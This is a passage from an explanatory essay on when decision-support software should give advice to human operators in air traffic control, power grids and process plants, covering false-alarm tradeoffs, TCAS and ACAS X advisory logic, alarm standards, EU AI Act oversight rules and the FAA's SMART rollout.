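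Rehearsals should also include some wrong recommendations whose faults an operator could find in the time available. If every simulated recommendation is right, operators can do well by accepting all of them, and the rehearsals may teach them only to approve faster. The puzzle experiments suggest that habits formed under a timer can persist.

Operators can also agree beforehand how to settle disagreements. In the example, a fixed rule would remove the 20 seconds needed to choose between the plans, so even a disagreement would take only 55 seconds. But a rule that always favours either the software or the operator makes the other's plan pointless. A rule such as "make whichever output cut relieves the line more" uses both plans. It works only when one plan is clearly more cautious, so it cannot help a controller choose between turning left and turning right.

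An operator could go further and authorise an action in advance. For example, a grid operator might examine a switching plan in the afternoon and allow the software to carry it out if a particular line fails between six and eight that evening. The response would be automatic, but a person would have had time to judge that specific plan. The authorisation should lapse at eight o'clock, or earlier if the state of the grid no longer matches the one the operator examined. It should also appear in the shift handover, so that the action does not surprise the next operator.

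## How early an advisory can be issued before it becomes unreliable

Software cannot always issue reliable advisories early enough for operators to form their own plan first, compare it with the software's and still act in time, because forecasts are not accurate enough. In the MIT lecture *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, Hansman gives the example of an aircraft whose speed is uncertain by 15 knots. After two minutes, its position along the route is uncertain by half a nautical mile, which matters little when the required separation is five. After 20 minutes, the uncertainty is five nautical miles, as much as the required separation. A system that recommends turns 20 minutes ahead will therefore recommend many for aircraft that would have passed safely.

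Waiting improves the forecast but leaves the operator less time to respond. Hansman's lecture, which draws on slides by the engineer James Kuchar, calls an alert unnecessary if the operator would have avoided the hazard without it. It defines a missed detection as an incident that happens despite the alerting system, so an alert that sounds too late to help also counts as a missed detection.

### A thousand encounters at two thresholds

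In a hypothetical example, software examines 1,000 pairs of converging aircraft, 20 of which will lose separation unless somebody intervenes. The designer can set it to issue advisories early, on weak evidence, or late, on stronger evidence.

| | Early threshold | Late threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflicts caught | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| False alarm rate among the 980 safe pairs | 10% | 1% |
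| Unnecessary advisories | 98 | about 10 |
| Share of advisories that are right | 19 ÷ 117 = 16% | 18 ÷ 28 = about 65% |

The 10% false alarm rate applies to the safe pairs, which outnumber real conflicts 49 to 1, so 84% of the early advisories are unnecessary. The early threshold catches one more conflict and gives more time to deal with the other 18, but it also causes 88 extra interruptions.

The rarer real conflicts are, the larger the share of advisories that are false. If only two of the 1,000 pairs were real conflicts and the software detected them equally well, about 2% of the early advisories and 15% of the late ones would be right. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings. A warning system therefore looks unreliable in a well-run airspace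 or power grid, where little goes wrong.

The example also overstates how reliable recommendations are, since it counts an advisory as right whenever the conflict is real. An early advisory can identify a real conflict and still propose the wrong turn, because the aircraft may end up positioned differently than the software predicted.

EUROCONTROL's *Model-based performance evaluation of STCA operations* (2010) found a similar pattern in simulations of real settings for short-term conflict alert, the controller's last warning. Some settings were designed mainly to prevent collisions, while others were also designed to protect the required separation. Both kinds produced similar numbers of alerts in the most severe encounters, but the collision-focused settings produced far fewer in milder ones.

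### What false alarms do to the response

Operators who keep receiving unnecessary advisories may start to ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite work by Sorkin and Woods suggesting that a person with an automated aid may outperform a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

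In the example, the early threshold loses its advantage if operators ignore more than about 5% of its correct advisories. They would then deal with fewer than the 18 conflicts they would handle by acting on every correct late advisory. This comparison leaves out the benefit of the extra time, which could be large if some of the 18 late advisories came too late for operators to act. It also leaves out the time spent checking unnecessary advisories. At 15 seconds each, that would be nearly 25 minutes with the early threshold and about two and a half with the late one.

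Some operators may respond to every advisory, but more slowly. Hansman's lecture lists distrust and delayed response as consequences of alerting too early, so the operator's hesitation may use up part of the extra lead time. Late alerts can also reduce trust, as they did among drivers whose alarms sounded after they had begun to brake.

A false recommendation can do more harm than a false warning. A controller who checks and dismisses a false warning loses a few seconds, but one who accepts an unnecessary turn lengthens the flight and may create a conflict with a third aircraft.

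### Kuchar's curve

Kuchar's 1995 doctoral thesis, *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems*, dealt with how to compare such systems. His method compares two possible futures from the moment of a potential alert. In one, nobody issues the alert and the vehicle carries on. In the other, the operator receives the alert and tries to avoid the hazard. The two probabilities that matter are

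P(unnecessary alert) = 1 − P(incident without the alert)

P(successful alert) = 1 − P(incident with the alert)

Each threshold gives one point on a graph, with unnecessary alerts on the horizontal axis and successful ones on the vertical. The points form what Kuchar calls a System Operating Characteristic curve. A very late alert lies near the bottom left because it is seldom unnecessary and seldom successful. Alerting earlier moves the point up and to the right. The ideal system would be in the top left corner, where every alert succeeds and none is unnecessary.

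One of Kuchar's examples is a car approaching an obstacle. If *r* is the distance to the obstacle, *d* the distance needed for braking and *v* the speed, the alert comes

t = (r − d) ÷ v

seconds before the driver has to brake. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and needs 75 metres to stop. An alert at 135 metres then comes two seconds before the driver has to brake. A driver who reacts in one second stops with 30 metres to spare, but one who takes three seconds hits the obstacle. An alert at 195 metres would save the slower driver. It would also sound for many attentive drivers who were about to brake anyway.

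Reaction times in Kuchar's example are most often about a second, but some are much longer. Even with a perfect sensor, no single alert time can give every operator enough time to respond without also producing some unnecessary alerts. For an oil-pressure or fire alarm, Hansman considers it enough to test how well the detector distinguishes a fault from normal operation. Evaluating traffic, terrain and weather alerts requires testing the whole system, including the person who responds.

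Designers can easily confuse changing the alert threshold with improving the system. Changing the threshold moves the system along the curve that relates successful alerts to unnecessary ones, so reducing unnecessary alerts also reduces successful ones. Better sensors, quicker responses or a more effective manoeuvre can move the curve itself. In *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, Kuchar (1997) proposed using the curve to compare sensors and to compare swerving with braking. The curve's accuracy depends on the models of sensors, vehicles and people used to produce it, and the model of people is probably the hardest to get right.

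The designer still has to choose a point on the curve. In *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, Carpenter and Kuchar started from an acceptable level of danger. Their logic alerts when the probability of a collision exceeds a limit, and they aimed for no more than one accident in every thousand blunders that trigger alerts. Hansman points out that a designer who fixes the level of safety this way has less control over false alarms.

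An advisory system can also use more than one threshold. Terrain warning systems give a caution about 45 seconds before a predicted impact and tell the pilot to pull up at about 22 seconds. Yang and Kuchar defined four stages for conflicts between aircraft, based on the probability of conflict and how many avoidance manoeuvres the crew still had. Counting the remaining manoeuvres is sensible because an uncertain forecast matters less while the crew has several ways to avoid the conflict.

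### How TCAS decides when to advise

TCAS is the cockpit system whose climb advisory the Tupolev crew did not follow at Überlingen. It issues advisories in two stages, following fixed rules. Katz and colleagues explain them step by step.

The equipment first tracks the other aircraft by sending it a radio query, once a second or once every five seconds depending on the threat. The reply contains the aircraft's altitude, and the time it takes to arrive gives the distance, but direction is harder to estimate.

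The software then projects both flight paths forward as if neither aircraft will change speed or direction. For example, two aircraft eight miles apart and closing at 960 knots would meet in 30 seconds. The software compares the time to closest approach and the projected distance at that point with set thresholds.

Crossing the first set triggers a traffic advisory, which is only a warning to help the pilots find the other aircraft by eye. Crossing the second triggers a resolution advisory, which recommends a manoeuvre. At Überlingen, the resolution advisory came 14 seconds after the traffic advisory.

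To choose the manoeuvre, the software projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds in each for the pilot to respond. The software selects the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest approach, then the mildest advisory in that direction that gives the required separation. In an example from Katz's team, the required separation is 400 feet. Telling the pilot not to climb would not achieve this, and descending at 2,500 feet per minute would be more than necessary, so the system recommends descending at 1,500 feet per minute.

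If both aircraft have the equipment, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". The software can later strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

The five-second allowance for the pilot's response strongly affects how late an advisory can come. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 25 seconds from a collision, and one receives an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot responds in five seconds, the aircraft has 20 seconds to descend and ends up about 500 feet below the other. If the pilot takes 10 seconds, the gap is only 375 feet. An advisory issued 10 seconds earlier would give the slower pilot 625 feet, or let a prompt pilot descend more gently. But the software would have to project the aircraft's paths as straight lines for 35 seconds instead of 25, and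 more of the collisions it predicted would not have happened even without an advisory.

Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and follow its advisories. TCAS's rules also produce many nuisance alerts in dense traffic near airports, where pilots may be keeping apart by sight. Engineers have struggled to correct this because changing one rule can affect safety and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict.

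### Counting the chance to advise later

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces most of these rules with a table of expected penalties. Designers assign a very large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. For each combination of relative height, vertical speeds, previous advisory and time remaining, the table gives the expected penalty for each possible advisory and for issuing none. The system selects the option with the lowest expected penalty.

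A computer fills in the table beforehand, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. In simplified form, the cost of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, such as the nuisance of an advisory. P is the probability that situation *s′* comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best action *a′* available then. The probabilities account for random changes in the other aircraft's path and for a pilot response delay that varies instead of being fixed at five seconds.

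The last term is what makes waiting a real option. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 1. The other aircraft is at nearly the same height and might go above or below. If the system recommends a climb now, there is a 2% chance that the other aircraft climbs too and they collide:

advise now: 1 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 21

If it waits five seconds, there is a 60% chance that the other aircraft moves clear and nobody needs an advisory. In the other 40% of cases, the right direction will be obvious, though the later start leaves a 3% chance of collision:

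wait, then advise if necessary: 0.40 × (1 + 0.03 × 1,000) = 12.4

Waiting is better here, but if the delay left a 10% chance of collision, the penalty for waiting would be about 40 and the system should advise at once. A calculation that compared advising now with never advising would have favoured an immediate advisory in both cases. Winder and Kuchar's *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* presents this ability to account for future decisions as a main benefit of the method.

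Katz and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a simplified version of the ACAS X table. When two aircraft are in level flight at nearly the same height, the best policy is to delay an advisory until it is clear which will be higher. The table also gives no advisory in the last moments before a collision that neither a climb nor a descent could prevent.

This method makes the trade-off explicit, but people still have to decide how many nuisance alerts to accept to prevent one collision. The developers spent 15 months adjusting and testing the system, and had to satisfy regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations. Katz's team, which includes people who worked on ACAS X, reports a large reduction in undesired alerts.

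Other control rooms may struggle to copy this approach. The developers had nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States to model how aircraft behave near one another, but a chemical plant may have no record of the fault its operators most need to predict. The policy also relies on pilots following the advisory. If operators are free to reject a recommendation, the probabilities have to account for how often they do so and how long they take to decide.

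### When reading the advice costs more than it is worth

An accurate advisory can still arrive at a bad moment, because reading it delays the operator's action. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (1995) worked out how to weigh the value of information against this delay for flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston.

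If something seemed wrong while an engine was firing, the engineers had to decide whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the Shuttle, but stopping too early could leave the Shuttle too slow and force it to ditch in the ocean. Their main screen was crowded with readings, and they could request more data.

Horvitz and Barry define the net value of showing an extra piece of information, *e*, to someone who already has information *E*:

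net value = EU[A\*(E + e), t(E + e)] − EU[A\*(E), t(E)]

A\* is the best action given what is on the screen, and *t* is the time needed to read it. EU is the expected utility of taking that action at that time:

EU[A, t] = Σ p(Hⱼ | all the data) × u(A, Hⱼ, t)

Each Hⱼ is a possible state of the engine, such as a leak or a faulty sensor, and *u* is how good the outcome would be. The computer has all the data, so it can use them to score the decision an engineer would make after seeing only some.

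Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a low pressure reading would lead the engineer to stop the engine, with an expected utility of 60. A graph of recent readings would show that the sensor is probably faulty, and continuing would then have an expected utility of 90. The graph takes 10 seconds to read. If each second of delay reduces utility by one point, the value of showing the graph is 90 − 10 − 60 = 20. If each second reduces it by four points, the value is 90 − 40 − 60 = −10, and the engineer would do better without the graph.

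Information that would not change the action has no benefit in this calculation and only adds delay. Confirmation might still save time for an operator who would otherwise keep checking.

The formula assumes that the engineer chooses the best action for the information shown. For less expert users, Horvitz and Barry instead use the probability of each action the person might take. Showing an accurate advisory then has little value if the operator has learned to ignore it, because it is unlikely to change what the operator does. Horvitz and Barry asked people who trained flight engineers to model what trainees at different stages would believe, but found that this took considerable effort.

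An earlier version of Horvitz and Barry's system, Vista-II, went into service at Mission Control in 1993. When the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, it listed the possible faults by likelihood and the possible actions by expected utility. The value calculation came later, in a prototype of Vista-III that used colour to highlight the data most worth reading. Horvitz and Barry say that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but report no comparison of decisions made with and without it.

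Their method could also govern when to display a recommendation, since they note that it applies to the output of automated reasoning as well as to sensor data. When the operator has an hour to decide, reading the recommendation takes almost none of that time, and the main question is whether it is accurate enough to improve the decision. With 30 seconds left, a correct recommendation may be worth showing only if the operator can understand it at a glance.

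### Warning a grid operator 35 minutes ahead

A 2021 competition scored lead time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition, in which about 100 participants wrote software to run a simulated power grid for a week at a time. The simulator disconnected a line about once a day, and demand and renewable output varied. Lines that stayed overloaded for too long also disconnected, which could lead to a blackout.

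The software controlled the grid itself but could raise an alarm for one of three regions when it predicted that it might fail. The organisers wanted the operator to have time to study the problem properly, so an alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout, ideally 35.

Each alarm used one unit of an attention budget, which held at most three units and recovered 1.5 units a day. Software that raised alarms too often would have no units left when an alarm was necessary.

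The alarm score for each week was 100 if there was no blackout and −200 if there was a blackout without a valid alarm. For a blackout with a valid alarm, the score was

100 × [1 − (|35 − lead time in minutes| ÷ 25)²] × F

where F is 1 if the alarm named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. The formula as printed in the paper has no square, but the scores listed for individual weeks fit only the squared version. An alarm in the right region 45 minutes ahead would score 84, and one 15 minutes ahead would score 36. Missing the window altogether was far worse than being a little early or late. This score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

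The two best programs each avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. These nine alarms came 15 to 45 minutes before the blackouts. Judging by the scores, only one of them named the right region, so an operator would usually have started studying the wrong part of the grid.

Most of the alarms were unnecessary. The winner raised 0.63 a day, or roughly 80 over about 132 simulated days, and correctly predicted five blackouts. The share of correct alarms was lower than for the early threshold in the aircraft example, but an operator might tolerate this more easily because there were fewer than five alarms a week.

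An alarm raised too early can use up the budget needed for a later one. In one week, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before its blackout, which was too early to count, and then ran out of budget. The winning program kept the same grid running for about four days longer and still had enough budget to raise an alarm 20 minutes before its own blackout.

Marot's team also tested simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios, all of which ended in a blackout. When the software took no action, a rule based on overloads and disconnected lines gave a valid alarm in 14 scenarios. When capable software was running the grid, the same rule gave one in only 10. Overloads no longer meant a blackout was coming, because the software often fixed them. The same problem would arise with a skilled operator, who resolves many of the conflicts a system predicts.

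A second rule simulated the loss of each vulnerable line ahead of time and raised an alarm if the loss would cause a serious overload. Valid alarms rose from 14 to 21 without protective action and from 10 to 13 with it. A system can warn well in advance that the grid would not survive the loss of a line, even if it cannot predict when the line will fail.

The competition involved no human operators, so the attention budget and the 35-minute ideal were the organisers' assumptions. The alarms also signalled a need for attention without recommending an action. A recommendation might need less lead time, since the operator would have a proposed action to start from, but it would have to identify the correct region.

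### Planning an hour ahead and advising later

In air traffic research from 2026, lead times range from about half a minute to an hour, depending on how much is already known about what will happen. *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) simulated more than 900 forced landings in recorded traffic around Washington, D.C. Its software plans a path for the aircraft in trouble and advises others to move out of the way. It found a workable advisory for all 575 conflicts and took at most 5.7 seconds, including one second for data transmission.

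Of those advisories, 93.5% met the 35-second threshold in a US standard for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. The rest probably fell short mainly because emergencies happen without warning. The 5.7 seconds do not include the time a pilot would need to decide whether to comply.

The software allows for errors in position by adding them to the required separation. It treats two aircraft as safely apart horizontally only if

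estimated distance > required distance + possible position error

A larger allowance, measured in miles, catches more real conflicts but also moves more aircraft that were never in danger. Choosing it involves the same tradeoff as choosing a threshold in seconds.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a system that looks much further ahead. It simulates up to an hour of traffic, including the aircraft in a sector and those due within 15 minutes. It tests each plan against changes in the wind, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact, and rejects any plan that fails. It repeats the process every few seconds.

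Such a long horizon is more plausible because Mallard works in airspace with fixed, satellite-guided lanes. Aircraft stay close to their lanes, so most of the uncertainty is about when they will reach each point. Mallard therefore ties instructions to positions instead of times, for example "turn left when lateral separation exceeds 5 nautical miles". It can choose a turn early and issue it only when the aircraft are in the right place.

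Kent's team has so far reported only discussions with UK controllers and tests in simplified scenarios, and has not reported a false alarm rate. A plan that has to work in every simulated problem may also move aircraft to avoid problems that never occur. But separating planning from issuing would be useful even if a person gave the instructions. A controller could see the proposed turn and its condition several minutes ahead, assess both, and still wait for the aircraft to reach the right positions before committing to the turn.

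## What rules require and how deployed systems time their advice

The main rules and standards leave designers most of the choice over whether advice reaches operators before or after they form their own judgement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act focuses on the operator's ability to disagree with the software, while ISA-18.2, an alarm standard for process plants, focuses on the time available to respond. A system could satisfy both with either order.

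### The ability to disagree

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias, and to "disregard, override or reverse" that output.

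A grid operator can have the ability to reject a recommended switching plan whether the software shows it at once or only after the operator has drawn up their own. Awareness of bias is also a modest safeguard. In the 1994 flight-planning experiment, several of the pilots who accepted the computer's poor route had worked out alternatives and rejected them, so a reminder not to rely automatically on the computer might not have helped them.

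Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision. One could argue that operators with only ten seconds to veto a system's action, as Patriot missile crews had, do not effectively oversee the system. That reading seems right to me, but it would rule out only very short veto periods and would not favour either order.

The Act does prescribe a procedure for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation using the system generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Both check an answer the software has already given, so even this procedure is advice-first. Legislators were evidently willing to specify who must do what before an action, but they did not do so for control rooms.

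Article 6 exempts some systems from the high-risk class, including those intended "to improve the result of a previously completed human activity". This exemption could reward letting people judge first, but it applies only if the system poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A critic that persuades a grid operator to drop a dangerous plan has influenced the outcome, as its designers intended, so it would probably not qualify.

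Article 14 also covers only part of control work. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. A tool that warns of a dangerous overload fits that description more easily than one that finds a cheaper way to relieve congestion. The EU has also delayed the duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws.

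Air traffic control and railways are not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. For aviation, Article 108 instead requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation safety rules. The protection that Article 14 gives air traffic controllers in Europe will therefore depend mainly on how those rules are worded.

### What European aviation guidance adds

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reported in November 2025 that the public had three months to comment. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as a generic framework that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would incorporate into the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA's list of regulations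 that may change includes those on air traffic services and controller licensing, so the rules could eventually affect training as well as software.

Until then, EASA's fullest account of what it expects is its guidance for machine learning applications, whose second issue appeared in 2024. EASA divides the applications into levels. Level 1 systems help people take in information or choose an action. At Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, the software can make decisions automatically while a person oversees it.

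A recommended turn belongs to Level 1 whether the controller sees it before or after making a plan. The levels describe how much of the work the software does, as the scales of automation from 1978 and 2000 did, but they don't specify when it gives advice.

The guidance covers timing mainly for explanations. Under it, developers should define when an explanation will be available, taking into account the urgency of the situation and the user's needs. A developer could therefore show a recommended turn immediately and give the reason only on request. This might suit a conflict two minutes away, but with 20 minutes left, the controller would be given a turn to accept before seeing any of the facts needed to check it.

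For the more collaborative Level 2 systems, the guidance comes closer to specifying whether the person or the software should propose a strategy first. In normal operations, the software should be able to recognise that a person's strategy is suboptimal and argue for a better one. In abnormal operations, it should be able to share its diagnosis and a strategy for resolving the problem. The first ability requires the person to have a plan already, as with the critiquing systems in blood banks, while the second does not. This roughly matches the case for giving advice earlier when time is short, although abnormal situations can also unfold slowly. The guidance covers what the software should be able to do, so a person in normal operations could still see its strategy before forming their own.

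In a paper for a 2026 aviation conference, EASA asked for a "clear and workable human role", including training, alerting, override and recovery, and warned that placing a human in the loop is not enough. This is a better test than Article 14's list of abilities, because an operator may be able to override a system but have no workable way to decide whether to. However, a developer could claim to meet this test whether the advice comes before or after the operator's own judgment, and would need evidence from operators to support the claim.

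### Time to respond in process plants

ISA-18.2 comes from the International Society of Automation, a professional body, and companies adopt it as good practice. It defines an alarm as a signal of a condition "requiring a timely response". If a signal requires no action from the operator, it should not be an alarm.

Before a plant installs an alarm, its staff should record what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long the operator has. The standard defines this allowable response time, which is the same as the time budget, as the time from the alarm to the last moment when corrective action can still avoid the consequence. Suppose a tank will overflow 12 minutes after a high-level alarm, and the inlet valve takes two minutes to close. The operator then has 10 minutes to respond, which is just enough for someone who needs nine minutes to judge the situation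 first and then consider the software's remedy.

The recorded response is a recommendation that people wrote long before the fault. If the plant shows it beside the alarm, the operator receives advice first, even without AI. The engineers who wrote it had more time to think than software has when it must produce a plan during the fault. But they could not know, for example, which pump would be out of service when the fault occurred, so the operator still has reason to check the plant's condition before following the response.

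Under the standard's guidance, an operator can also manage at most about 12 alarms an hour over long periods, or one every five minutes. An operator who spent nine minutes on each, as in the tank example, would fall behind even though each alarm allowed enough time. A designer who wants operators to judge the situation before seeing the AI's advice therefore has to check the total workload as well as each deadline.

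The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers operator support systems in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700). Its staff use the guidelines to review control-room designs, including whether an aid can explain its advice. The guidelines are not regulations, and a plant can justify a different design, so even a guideline on when advice should appear would not bind a plant.

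### Advice two hours ahead in American airspace

The most prominent new system is the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which neither of the European texts governs. In April 2026, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said controllers would learn of a small change to one flight path that could remove a conflict "an hour and a half, two hours" ahead, according to AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*.

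Taken literally, this would be hard to do. With the 15-knot uncertainty in the MIT lecture's example, an aircraft's position would be uncertain by 30 nautical miles after two hours, six times the required separation. If the aircraft has not yet taken off, a ten-minute delay at the gate would shift its position by 75 nautical miles at 450 knots. No software could reliably predict that two particular aircraft would come too close. Software could more plausibly predict that too many flights would reach the same area at about the same time, because errors in the predictions for individual flights partly cancel out.

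The system the FAA bought, SMART, works on that second problem. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract in June, describes it as coordinating schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart. The vendor's chief executive said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that SMART is for traffic managers, who manage the airspace as a whole, and that controllers will still keep aircraft apart. Its advice therefore goes to someone other than the controller in Duffy's example.

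The FAA began limited use of an AI-enabled air traffic control tool around Washington, D.C., on 21 September. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, the agency said at the launch that its staff review every recommendation and that local leaders can "accept or pass". According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington send advice to the FAA's national Command Center, which sends it to local managers, who decide.

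None of these accounts mentions anyone making a plan before seeing SMART's. By the time a local manager receives a recommendation, two other groups have reviewed it and let it through. Their reviews may catch errors, but they may also make the recommendation harder to refuse, because refusing it also means disagreeing with colleagues. If each group assumes that another has checked the weather, the three reviews together could be less thorough than a single careful review.

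The number of flights is a better reason for this arrangement than lack of time, because nobody could draw up a separate route for each flight before seeing SMART's proposals. Lack of time is a poor reason because routing flights around storms hours ahead leaves time to think. That task is also close to the one in the flight-planning experiment. Managers could still decide the larger questions themselves, such as which side of a storm the traffic should pass, before looking at the proposals.

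### A trial in all 22 centres

On 10 November the FAA extended SMART nationwide, to all 22 of its en route centres. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that 24 House Democrats objected because the extension came only 50 days into a planned 90-day validation. By that count, the validation would end on 20 December. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the agency was still validating the tool with airlines, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit.

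The lawmakers asked for the benchmarks that would show the tool was ready to expand, but Bedford did not name any. They also asked how the FAA measures the reliability and use of the recommendations. An acceptance rate would measure only use, because managers who accept 95% of the recommendations may have an excellent tool or may have stopped checking it.

As an example of what SMART might do, Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. He thought SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find other routes. They might have, but a forecast can also be wrong, and planners who trusted a wrong one could send flights towards the storm.

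Controllers would have to handle the traffic created by such a mistake without having seen the recommendation that caused it. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* says that the tool is meant to cut delays, not to improve safety, and Bedford told the hearing that it is separate from the systems controllers use. Both points make a direct hazard less likely, but a poor routing decision could still overload a sector. The controllers' union told WWNO in September that it had played no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool (*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

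### Research assistants for grids, railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project that runs until March 2027, is building assistants that work much closer to the moment of action. Its partners include the Dutch and French grid operators and the Swiss railways. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), the assistant monitors the network, anticipates events, recommends actions and then collects the operator's feedback to learn from.

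Bessa's *AINETUS* shows an interface where an operator would see a live view of the network, notifications about risks, and "AI-based suggestions that operators can adopt". In the interface as shown, a suggestion has no effect until the operator adopts it, and the operator does not have to enter a plan beforehand.

The framework allows other arrangements, because the assistant selects how it interacts with the operator. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list four forms of support, one of which, animation, requires the person to reflect or contribute. A dispatcher might have to name the train to hold before seeing the software's choice, which would be judgement-first order. But the dispatcher could also contribute by commenting, when asked, on a choice already displayed.

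Another form, mirroring, shows operators patterns in their own decisions, including their biases. If a dispatcher has accepted recommendations all month, the record largely shows the software's patterns instead. Having operators judge before seeing the advice, at least some of the time, would provide the independent decisions that mirroring needs.

The framework also has a regulatory officer check that the final decision meets set standards. Checking before every action would use up time the operator needs. The check makes more sense as an audit afterwards, or as a check on the system before anybody uses it.

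These assistants are being tested in simulated networks, whereas TenneT's operators already use GridOptions. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation* reports separate simulators for the three industries and a test plan with 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators. The team planned to combine the software components in April 2026 on a virtual machine at RTE, the French grid operator, for joint testing rather than control-room use.

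| System | Status | Who sees the advice | When | What must happen before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict notices as Duffy described them | Announced in April 2026 | The controller | 90 minutes to two hours before a conflict | The controller changes a flight path |
| SMART | On trial at 22 centres | FAA specialists and traffic managers, and airlines | Mainly before departure | FAA staff review it and local managers accept it; airlines decide which routes to file |
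| AI4REALNET assistants | On trial in simulators | Operators of grids, railways and air traffic | When the software anticipates or detects a problem | The operator adopts the suggestion |

The project's test plan includes protocols for measuring workload and trust, so its simulators could also be used to compare the two orders directly, which the formaldehyde plant experiments did not do. The project ends about eight months before the AI Act's duties start to apply to electricity supply, so any results would come in time to be useful.
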